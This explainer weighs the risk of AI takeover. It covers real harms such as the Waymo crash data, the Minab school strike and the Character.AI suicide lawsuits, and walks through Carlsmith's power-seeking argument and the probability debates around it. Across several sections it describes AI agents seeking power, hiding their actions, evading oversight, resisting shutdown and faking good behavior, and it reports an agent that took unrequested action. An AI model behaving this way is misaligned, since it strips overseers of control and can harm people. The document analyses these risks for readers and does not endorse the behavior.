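# Are AI Systems Physically Dangerous? The Case For and Against the "Matrix Scenario" of AI Takeover

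## What "physically dangerous" and "the Matrix scenario" mean

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain effective control over the world against the wishes of humans. Its popular name is "the Matrix scenario", after the 1999 film *The Matrix*, in which machines have already taken control. Takeover is the most extreme way AI could physically harm people, and it requires a different kind of evidence from more ordinary harms. A car with faulty software can kill a pedestrian, and explaining the death doesn't require a theory of machine goals. No takeover has ever happened, so the case for expecting one has to rest much more heavily on argument.

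The idea of machines taking over is older than the computer. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold "supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, warned the public to expect that intelligent machines would eventually "take control". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how this could happen. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat humans at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build a smarter successor, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the worry in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), but assumed less than Good did, suggesting that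 a system able to improve its own architecture might be enough to start the process. For much of the time between Good's work and Bostrom's, academics wrote little about the idea while Hollywood made many films about it, which is probably why its popular name comes from a film.

### Four routes to bodily harm

AI can lead to injury or death in four ways, and people who argue about its dangers often switch from one to another without noticing.

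A machine under an AI system's control can have an accident, as when a driverless car fails to brake. People can also use AI as a weapon, for instance by sending out a drone that picks its own targets, in which case the system may be working as its user intends. An AI system can also act through other computers or people, for example by sending a command to a water pump or paying somebody to deliver a package. The Ukrainian article *Наскільки ймовірними є сценарії «Термінатора» чи «Матриці»* (InternetUA, 2026) describes a common version of this fear, in which a cyberattack brings down the power grid, stopping hospital life support and water pumps. Lastly, AI could take control from humans, and any bodily harm would come afterwards, when people could no longer prevent it.

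Academic writers usually divide the subject by cause. Vold and Harris borrow a scheme of accidents, misuse and structural risks. A structural risk arises when the technology changes its surroundings, for example by feeding an arms race, in a way that makes disaster more likely even if no system malfunctions and nobody means harm. Under that scheme, a takeover by a system with unintended goals counts as an accident, as does a car crash caused by a faulty system. Grouping them by cause is defensible, but they have very little in common in scale or remedy, because nobody could recall a system that had taken over the way a manufacturer recalls a car.

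Keeping the routes apart also makes disagreements easier to follow, because people can dismiss one route and still fear another. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, written from a neuroscientist's view, accepts "failures in life-critical applications and weaponization by bad actors" as real risks but says it is puzzling that anyone expects robots to seize power of their own volition. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2021 that the android of the *Terminator* films was unlikely to become a reality in the coming decades, "if ever at all", according to Prothom Alo's *Will AI really destroy humanity?*, an AFP report. Yet the group regards giving machines the power to decide on life and death as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

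### Agents, misalignment, superintelligence and loss of control

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps toward a goal, using tools such as a computer. For example, an agent told to "get me to Lisbon by Friday" might search the airlines, reject a connection that is too tight and buy a different ticket, whereas a chatbot that only answers a question about flights is not an agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that this difference matters for safety because an agent chooses intermediate steps, acts, checks the result and continues without approval at every stage. A single instruction can therefore grow into a series of actions that no person has reviewed.

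Misalignment means that an AI system has goals or behavior that its developers did not intend. Peter S. Park, an AI safety researcher, gave an example to the journalist Caddy (2023) in *What the Best Sci-Fi Franchise of the Century Got Right*. Someone asked AutoGPT, an early agent built on ChatGPT, to research tax avoidance schemes. It finished the task and then, without being asked, alerted the UK's tax authority. Park thinks the system created a new goal for itself. It could equally have misread its instructions, and the two are hard to tell apart from the outside. Either way, the behavior was mild, even public-spirited, so the example shows that misalignment need not involve malice.

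Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A system would qualify if it could negotiate far better than the best diplomats, design chips far better than the best engineers, and do about as well at nearly every other intellectual task. It would not need to be conscious or have a body.

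Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that affect them. Suppose a country lets an AI system run its power grid, dismisses the engineers who used to run it, and later discovers that the system is cutting off hospitals to balance the load. If officials can shut the system down and return to manual operation, they still have control, even if the change takes an expensive week. If they can shut it down but doing so would black out the country for months, because nobody remembers how to run the grid without it, they have lost control.

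Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems, and resisting shutdown. These are the abilities of a system that escapes its operators' control. The grid example involves hardly any of them, because the operators hand over control themselves and find out too late that they cannot take it back.

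### The film and the label

In the Wachowskis' film *The Matrix*, a programmer called Neo learns that the 1999 city where he lives is a computer simulation. The real year is about 2199. In the 21st century, humanity lost a war against intelligent machines it had built. Humans had darkened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, and the machines responded by growing people in pods and harvesting their bodies' energy. The machines run the simulation, called the Matrix, to keep their captives docile. A few free people hold out in an underground refuge, Zion, and Neo joins their rebellion.

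In the film, machines keep humans alive but powerless. The energy scheme makes no sense, and Caddy notes that many critics have pointed out how inefficient human batteries would be. Whether machines in control would have a better reason to keep people alive is a separate question.

Journalists have used *The Matrix* as shorthand for AI takeover for years. The Los Angeles Times' *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (2020) listed it with *I, Robot* and the *Terminator* films as a familiar story of AI overthrowing humanity. In September 2026, amid a wave of public alarm about AI, InternetUA asked in a headline how likely the "Terminator" or "Matrix" scenarios were, and NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming* (Rivers, Nadworny et al., 2026) said killer-AI films now feel "more real than ever".

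The shorthand is loose, though. When Caddy asked what the *Matrix* films had got right, the answers concerned three different dangers. Park talked about humans failing to control advanced systems. Debra Benita Shaw, who studies humans and technology at the University of East London, talked about workers in Kenya who earned $2 an hour removing toxic text from ChatGPT's language, and called the film "spot on" for that reason. Beth Singler of the University of Zurich worried that people trust AI too much and overlook the wealthy individuals and states behind it. Only Park's answer is about takeover. "The Matrix scenario" is a usable label if it means machines taking control of the world from humans, with the film's outcome as one way that could end.

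### The dispute over film comparisons

Many people who write about existential risk from AI dislike comparisons with films. They usually object to *The Terminator*, in which a military computer network, Skynet, starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity and later sends an android back in time to kill the mother of a resistance leader. In a 2021 podcast, the journalist Kelsey Piper called it ridiculous to imagine that robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and arrive with guns, and thought such stories had damaged work on AI risk. In 2018, the podcaster Sam Harris spoke of "a cartoon fear", and his guest, the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

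Their objection is about what would cause the harm. Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject, which appears in World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), is that an AI could destroy people without loving or hating them, because it had another use for their atoms. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that catastrophic behavior does not imply malevolent intention, because a badly specified objective or a reckless institution can also produce it. Vold and Harris fault Hollywood for fixating on conscious machines that decide to destroy humans. Someone who believes that an AI would harm people only out of hatred may stop worrying after finding no hatred in a chatbot.

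The pseudonymous writer skluug, who collected the remarks by Piper, Harris and Yudkowsky in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the critics misread the film. Skynet attacks in the first film because it classes all people as a threat, and in the second because its operators panic and try to shut it down. In both cases it acts from self-preservation, not hatred, and researchers fear roughly the same from a system that treats human interference as an obstacle to its goal. On this view, the films and the real concern share the premises that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may have different goals from theirs. On honesty, skluug adds that an advocate who says the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then describes machines killing everyone, will leave listeners wondering what they have misunderstood.

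Matthew Yglesias, whose interview with Piper prompted the post, mostly agrees in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He thinks the apt part of the story is Skynet launching the missiles, which happens offscreen. He considers the android with the shotgun a distraction, since a computer doesn't need a body to fire a missile. Yglesias also counts it in the films' favor that they annoy AI researchers who dismiss the danger, but this is a weak argument, since the researchers may be annoyed because the films are wrong. *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that they are, rejecting the premise that a sufficiently intelligent machine will do whatever it must to survive. The comparison therefore draws objections both from people who think it makes a real danger look silly and from people who think it makes an imaginary one look real.

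Much of the disagreement is about what "like the film" refers to. skluug is right about the script, but an explainer on the same forum, *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment*, attributes the field's dislike to pop culture's view of Skynet as malicious when it is simply amoral. A correct reading of the script does not change how audiences understood the film.

*The Matrix* is harder to defend on motive, as skluug concedes, because its machine villain gives an impassioned speech likening humanity to a plague. But this villain is one program with its own ambitions, while the machines in general farm people for energy, a form of exploitation that doesn't require hatred. A more serious fault is that both films give humans some chance of winning, and skluug suggests this is because there would otherwise be no movie. The comparison is fair for the two premises, but it is a poor guide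 to how a conflict with a much more capable opponent would go.

### Three endpoints

"The end of humanity" can mean several things, and an argument for one of them is often too weak to support another. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes. Extinction means that no humans are left alive. Irreversible collapse means that humanity permanently loses the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilization, though people may still be alive. Permanent disempowerment means that humans lose meaningful influence over what happens and any realistic way to regain it, though they may stay healthy and rich. Most scholars include outcomes other than extinction among existential risks, and Vold and Harris could find only one author who restricts the term to extinction.

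None of the three outcomes has to involve the others. A war could leave a few million farmers who govern their own villages but can never again build an industrial society, perhaps because the knowledge and the accessible resources are gone. That would be irreversible collapse without extinction or rule by machines. In a prosperous world of ten billion people, AI systems could make every consequential decision, with no vote, court or strike able to change one. That would be disempowerment if it were permanent, even though civilization was running smoothly. Extinction is a slightly awkward case because it also ends civilization and human influence, but neither has to be lost beforehand. Vold and Harris mention a gamma ray burst that strikes the entire planet, which would kill people who had been fully in charge of a working civilization the day before.

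The death toll alone does not determine which endpoint, if any, has been reached. A Scientific American article on extinction considers an AI system that launches all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The result would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive and could potentially rebuild the species. It would be the worst disaster in history, but if the survivors did rebuild, it would not meet the definition of any of the three endpoints.

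The distinctions also affect what a probability means. Sienicki and Sienicki count any of the three events as an existential catastrophe, so avoiding catastrophe means avoiding all three, and they warn against multiplying the separate chances. Suppose, for illustration, that after an AI disaster humanity had a 90% chance of avoiding each event. The chance of avoiding all three would be 90% if they always occurred together and 70% if no two ever did. Multiplication gives about 73%, which is correct only if the events are independent. They probably are not, since a collapse could make both of the others more likely. The Tom's Hardware headline *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* concerns extinction alone, so readers can compare it with an estimate of "existential risk" only if they know which events that estimate covers.

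Permanence is the hardest part of these definitions to meet. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that dependence on AI, or even a long interruption of human control, is not yet permanent disempowerment, because people may still recover. By that standard, *The Matrix* itself does not quite show permanent disempowerment, since nearly everyone is in a pod but Zion still stands and the rebels have a chance.

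## Physical harm that AI systems already cause

AI systems already injure people, and some have contributed to deaths. The main cases involve driverless cars, robots, military targeting software and chatbots. It is usually easier to establish who was hurt than how much the AI contributed.

### Driverless cars

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone. Despite the software's failures, the board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing factor.

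One death is little evidence of how dangerous driverless cars are in general. Judging that requires crash rates, and the largest set comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Through June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The company calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. Its rates imply roughly 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers. These counts include crashes regardless of fault, such as those in which another driver ran into a Waymo.

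Waymo did this analysis itself, so the method deserves a close look. Federal rules require Waymo to report the crashes it counts, anyone can download the data, and peer-reviewed journals have published the approach. The human crash figure is less certain. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo scales the figure up to compensate, though the reduction would still be about 74% without this correction. A stronger objection is that the benchmark includes everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on similar roads in the same counties, even people who are drunk or texting. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with unimpaired drivers, but nobody has good figures for how many miles those drivers cover.

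An independent study also found Waymo's cars safer than human drivers, but by a smaller margin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 through 2024 with some 222 billion human-driven miles in the same places, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. Both results could be right, because Waymo's figures run to mid-2026 and count only crashes with injuries, whereas the institute counted any crash that drivers would have to report to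 the police. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts the study but argues that human drivers hurt so many people that beating them is no great achievement.

Even serious self-driving car crashes are often not caused by the software. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of the most serious Waymo crashes in the months to mid-2025. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened in Austin, when a front wheel came off and the passenger suffered a minor injury.

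None of these figures compare Waymo's cars with human drivers on freeways, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves freeways out. On November 11, 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Fortune, November 2026). Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. By November 30 it had also issued two safety recalls and, according to the car-news site Carscoops, did not yet have a fix for one of them. Quartz (2026) adds that the data come entirely from urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The cars therefore seem to be much safer than human drivers on the streets where they have driven most, but there is much less evidence about other roads.

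### Robots in factories, and humanoids

Robots were killing workers long before modern AI. In 1979, a robot arm struck and killed Robert Williams, the first known victim, at a Ford casting plant in Michigan. A conventional industrial robot repeats the movements an engineer programmed, even when somebody is in the way.

Official US counts of deaths and severe injuries involving robots are low. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health searched federal records of fatal injuries at work and found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. That is fewer than two a year, out of about 5,000 workplace deaths annually. In most of the 41 cases, a fixed robot moving under its own power struck the worker. Nathan Sanders and colleagues searched the severe injury reports that employers must file with the US workplace safety regulator and found 77 robot accidents from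 2015 through 2022, with mostly nonfatal injuries. Fixed robots mainly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. Employers don't have to report lesser injuries to that system, so the true number of people hurt is certainly higher.

Hardly any of this is evidence about AI, since a robot running a fixed program can also crush a hand. Humanoid robots are a better test because they are meant to work where people work, whereas factories protect workers from robot arms mainly with fences. Trained neural networks also increasingly control how humanoids move, which makes their movements harder to predict than a fixed routine.

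Humanoid robots were too rare to matter in the years those figures cover, and some of the most specific evidence since then is an allegation. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company, claiming to have been fired for warning that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. The complaint described a malfunctioning robot that cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure said that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that the allegations were false. If the refrigerator story is true, the incident was a near miss rather than an injury, but it suggests how a software fault could injure someone standing in the same spot.

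### Targeting software and the school in Minab

Palantir, an American software company, makes the Maven Smart System, which gathers military intelligence and helps officers turn it into a list of targets. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, the Pentagon relied on Maven to pick out top-priority targets and help choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that on the first day the system processed satellite images, drone footage, intercepted messages and more than 150 other feeds, and produced over 1,000 strike options. People still decided whether to fire. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

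The places they hit on the first morning included the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, estimates that the attack on the school killed at least 157 people, the vast majority of them children. Other counts range from just over 150 to more than 170.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Fragments from the site are consistent with the Tomahawk cruise missile, and video shows a Tomahawk striking the naval base next door on the same day. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks, and cites press reports that a preliminary military inquiry found American forces likely responsible. President Trump told reporters in March that Iran had done it. In July, when the Associated Press (2026) published its reconstruction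 of the attack, the administration had still not directly accepted blame.

Accounts of how a school became a target are also fairly consistent. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the school stood on land that had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's military, and that US databases still listed the site as military after it had changed. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, relays the chronology from a Bloomberg investigation. Walls apparently separated the school from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school had its own website and appeared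 on Google Maps. In 2026 the outdated entry went into Maven with the other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

Maven's role beyond that is much less certain, because the account comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. They said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on the software. Some users expected it to flag outdated or contradictory records, although it is unclear why. Work on target lists that used to take hours now took minutes, which left less time for confirmation. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such team looked at the Minab site before the launch.

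Palantir denies that its software was to blame. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that there is no evidence of a fault in the software, and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that software could have caught this kind of error, but it doesn't show that anyone had asked for such a check before the strike.

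Other reporting also plays down AI's role. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame humans, and the article explains that military AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base in Minab was a fixed site that the military had identified long before. Early reports had pointed to Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms, lists both Claude and Maven, but only as "alleged".

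According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. The reported error in the school case was an old database entry, which a system that recognized objects perfectly could also have passed along.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by releasing the findings of its investigation, but it has not done so. It opened the investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. By September, officials were saying that the full report had been nearly complete for months. In October, the left-leaning outlet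 Common Dreams reported in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) that the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections on November 3. On November 26, O'Connor wrote that the findings were still unreleased. A United Nations fact-finding mission had concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that its failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence".

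On the public evidence, people created the bad record and approved the strike. Maven probably sped up the process and gave some users the false impression that it had checked the records. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that strikes on civilians often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which copies existing procedures can make such errors happen faster. This kind of error predates Maven. In 1988, with essentially no AI involved, the US Navy shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

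A chatbot can also introduce a false assumption on its own. Torpey mentions a special operations analyst whose chatbot wrongly reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. The US military nearly boarded the ship.

### Chatbots and the deaths of young users

A chatbot can cause physical harm only by influencing what people do. The best-known cases involve Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversation with one of its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and had urged him to "come home" to it shortly before he died. In September 2025, the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old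 in Colorado who had died in 2023, filed a similar suit. They said that she had told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts and that it had not directed her to help.

No court has decided whether the chatbots caused these deaths. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, but that ruling decided only that the allegations, if true, would amount to a legal claim. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia, the Peralta family and several others, so no jury will weigh the evidence in those cases. Character.AI had by then closed open-ended chat to users under 18. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026.

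These cases are easier to assess than Minab in one respect, because chat logs show exactly what the software produced. It is harder to work out what would have happened without the chatbot. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and Setzer had seen a therapist about anxiety and mood problems. Teenagers may also turn to a chatbot because they are unhappy, in which case heavy use would often come before a suicide even if the chatbot did no harm. Among millions of young users, some will die by suicide whatever the chatbots say, so a handful of deaths can't show that a service raised the risk. Showing that would require comparing similar teenagers with and without the chatbot.

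None of this clears the company. A civil court requires proof only that the product more likely than not played a substantial part in the death, and a log in which a chatbot encourages a child toward death would be powerful evidence of that. A chatbot that continues a role-play with a child who mentions suicide is badly designed, whether or not it changed the outcome. Chatbots have probably contributed to some deaths, but nobody knows how many.

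### Accident, misuse or takeover

Software can hurt people, as it did when its failure to predict a pedestrian's path contributed to Herzberg's death. It is an open question whether such cases are also evidence about AI takeover.

Most of these harms are accidents. The Uber car and the factory robots failed in ways their makers did not intend, and if the families' allegations are right, so did Character.AI's chatbots. Minab is harder to classify because the attack was deliberate but, according to the reports, the officers believed they were hitting a military base. It looks more like over-reliance under time pressure than misuse, which would mean someone using Maven to find a school in order to bomb it. The pressure came from the Trump administration, which had demanded an overwhelming first day.

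None of these cases shows signs of a system gathering resources, hiding its actions or resisting correction. Loss of control would mean that people could no longer change or restrict a system. In these cases they still could, although too late to save those who died. Waymo's cars left the freeways when California ordered them off, Palantir changed Maven after the strike, and Character.AI barred minors from its open-ended chats.

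Minab therefore does not show that a machine uprising has begun. A century of car crashes was not evidence that cars had goals, and ordinary accidents involving AI could likewise kill thousands of people without making takeover any more likely.

These cases are also weak evidence against an AI takeover, though people often call the fear a fantasy on the grounds that every real case turns out to be a bug or a careless human. The argument that AI could take over is about systems that can plan over long periods and outwit the people in charge of them, and a robotaxi can do neither. Its good behavior counts only against the prediction that today's cars would rebel, which hardly anyone made. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real companies' computers during security tests are more relevant, because those agents were pursuing a goal through steps that nobody had approved.

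Minab may be relevant in a more limited way. If the officials' account is right, some officers trusted Maven to perform a check that it was not known to perform, after the military had cut most of the people who might have done it. That did not require Maven to seek power. It is a small version of the power grid example, in which the operators hand over a job and find out afterwards what they have lost, though the US military can still hire the people back.

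## The argument for AI takeover, and whether such systems will be built

The case for expecting an AI takeover is a chain of claims, mostly about systems that do not exist yet. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set it out as six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), so that critics could say which one they reject.

The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some kind of work that brings power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also have what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, meaning that they understand, about as well as a person does, what would happen if they had more computing power or if somebody tried to switch them off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans ahead but lacks strategic awareness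 because it models only the game. A powerful agent in this sense doesn't have to be a superintelligence, since it could be bad at most things.

Carlsmith's premises, all about the period up to 2070, are roughly these:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful agents.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build powerful agents that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
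4. Some deployed agents do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Power-seeking here means acquiring resources, access or influence as a means to some other goal. The third and fourth premises rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that these things are useful for almost any goal.

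### The arithmetic

Each premise's probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, and multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true. The fifth probability is the chance that people fail to stop AI systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage while grabbing power. Someone who finds the whole story far-fetched might instead give the fifth premise a 1% chance, partly because they doubt that anyone can build such systems. That could be a reasonable estimate for the premise taken alone, but multiplying it by the earlier estimates would count those doubts twice.

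Carlsmith gave the first premise 65%, based on forecasts of AI progress, and thought a figure below 10% would be "weirdly confident". He gave the second 80%, because many valuable tasks seem to need planning and an understanding of the world. He gave the third 40%. Developers do not directly control the objectives that training produces, but testing might expose most of the problems, and it is a fairly specific prediction that a system will successfully fake good behavior. He gave the fourth 65%, since some developers will be careless, though smaller accidents should have alerted people by then. He gave the fifth 40%, because a trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, far short of ending human control. He gave the last premise 95% but said he had not thought about it much.

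Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. After two premises the running total is 52%, after three it is 21%, and after four it is about 14%. The fifth brings it down to a little over 5%, and the sixth barely changes it.

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised the estimate to more than 10%. In November 2025, Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* gave a "double-digit" chance that the technology destroys humanity's future. The newer figure has no end date and isn't tied to the six premises, so the two are only roughly comparable.

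These figures are subjective estimates. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also worried that predictions this specific are usually wrong, and that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already found it alarming. However, the product of the six probabilities is strictly a lower bound, because a takeover could happen without all six premises being true, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of curiosity. Carlsmith thought this added a percentage point or two.

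### Does a long chain make the answer too low?

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about AI for two decades, thinks 5% is far too low and partly blames the method. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he points out that people who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities. If they assign about 50% to every step, an argument with *n* steps will get a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever its subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, so the result depends on how many steps the author divides the argument into.

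This is usually called the multiple-stage fallacy, and the standard example is a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him roughly even odds at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and the stages were not independent, because whatever carried him through the first few also helped with the rest. Soares thinks the same applies to AI. If the first few premises come true, whoever listed them probably understood something about the world, so the later ones should look much more likely.

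Carlsmith replied that some stories do need many separate things to happen. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. A takeover requires at least that someone builds the systems, that aligning them is hard, and that people fail to cope. He sees little reason for these to be closely linked, since the technical difficulty of alignment has little to do with when AI arrives or how competent governments are.

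Soares also argued that one can split the case for survival into conditions instead. Suppose that survival requires at least 20 more years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that people might survive with one of the three missing. That is fair, but the example does show that an outcome tends to look unlikely when it is presented as depending on a list of conditions.

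The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, to estimate the probability of each of the six premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2023) reports their median estimates. Soares gave off-the-cuff estimates for the same premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Soares |
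|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | about 5% | about 0.2% | about 69% |

The superforecasters' direct estimate of the overall chance was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. We would expect this if the objection is right, although the product of a group's medians can differ from its median overall estimate even if every member is consistent. The same effect appears in Soares's estimates, which were 77% using a three-step version of the argument and 69% using the six-step one.

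But a drop from 77% to 69% is small compared with the gap between Soares and Carlsmith. Soares's product is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and the third and fifth premises alone account for a factor of more than five. The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith about the first three premises, but their overall estimate was lower because they thought people would contain the damage. Soares expects that people would fail to contain it, partly because he thinks an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone. The method may well bias the total downward, but most of the disagreement is about what will happen.

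### A shorter version and a stronger one

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace reduces the argument to three steps to look for holes in it. First, if people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed. Second, if it is goal-directed, a future that met its goals would probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. Third, if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they could take control of it, either quickly or by slowly accumulating power.

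Grace's outline assumes that people build superhuman AI, so it doesn't address how likely that is or when. It also has no step where a trillion dollars of damage gives people a chance to react. Leaving these out makes the outline easier to remember, but its third step has to cover almost everything that Carlsmith divides between the fourth and fifth premises. "Goal-directed" may also mean something mild in the first step and something extreme in the second, a weakness that is easier to see in Grace's wording than in Carlsmith's longer version.

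Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the much stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). A sympathetic reviewer, in *Book Review*, spells out two conditions that the title omits, "under anything like present conditions" and "using anything close to current techniques", and would still add "probably" before "dies". MIRI says its research leadership would put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

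Carlsmith's 5% accounts for the chance that nobody builds powerful agents by 2070, so it isn't directly comparable to these numbers. Removing that possibility raises his figure to about 10%, still far below 90%. Some of the remaining gap exists because the book is about superintelligence, while Carlsmith's agents can be much weaker. Most of it comes from disagreement about whether people could align such systems or stop them.

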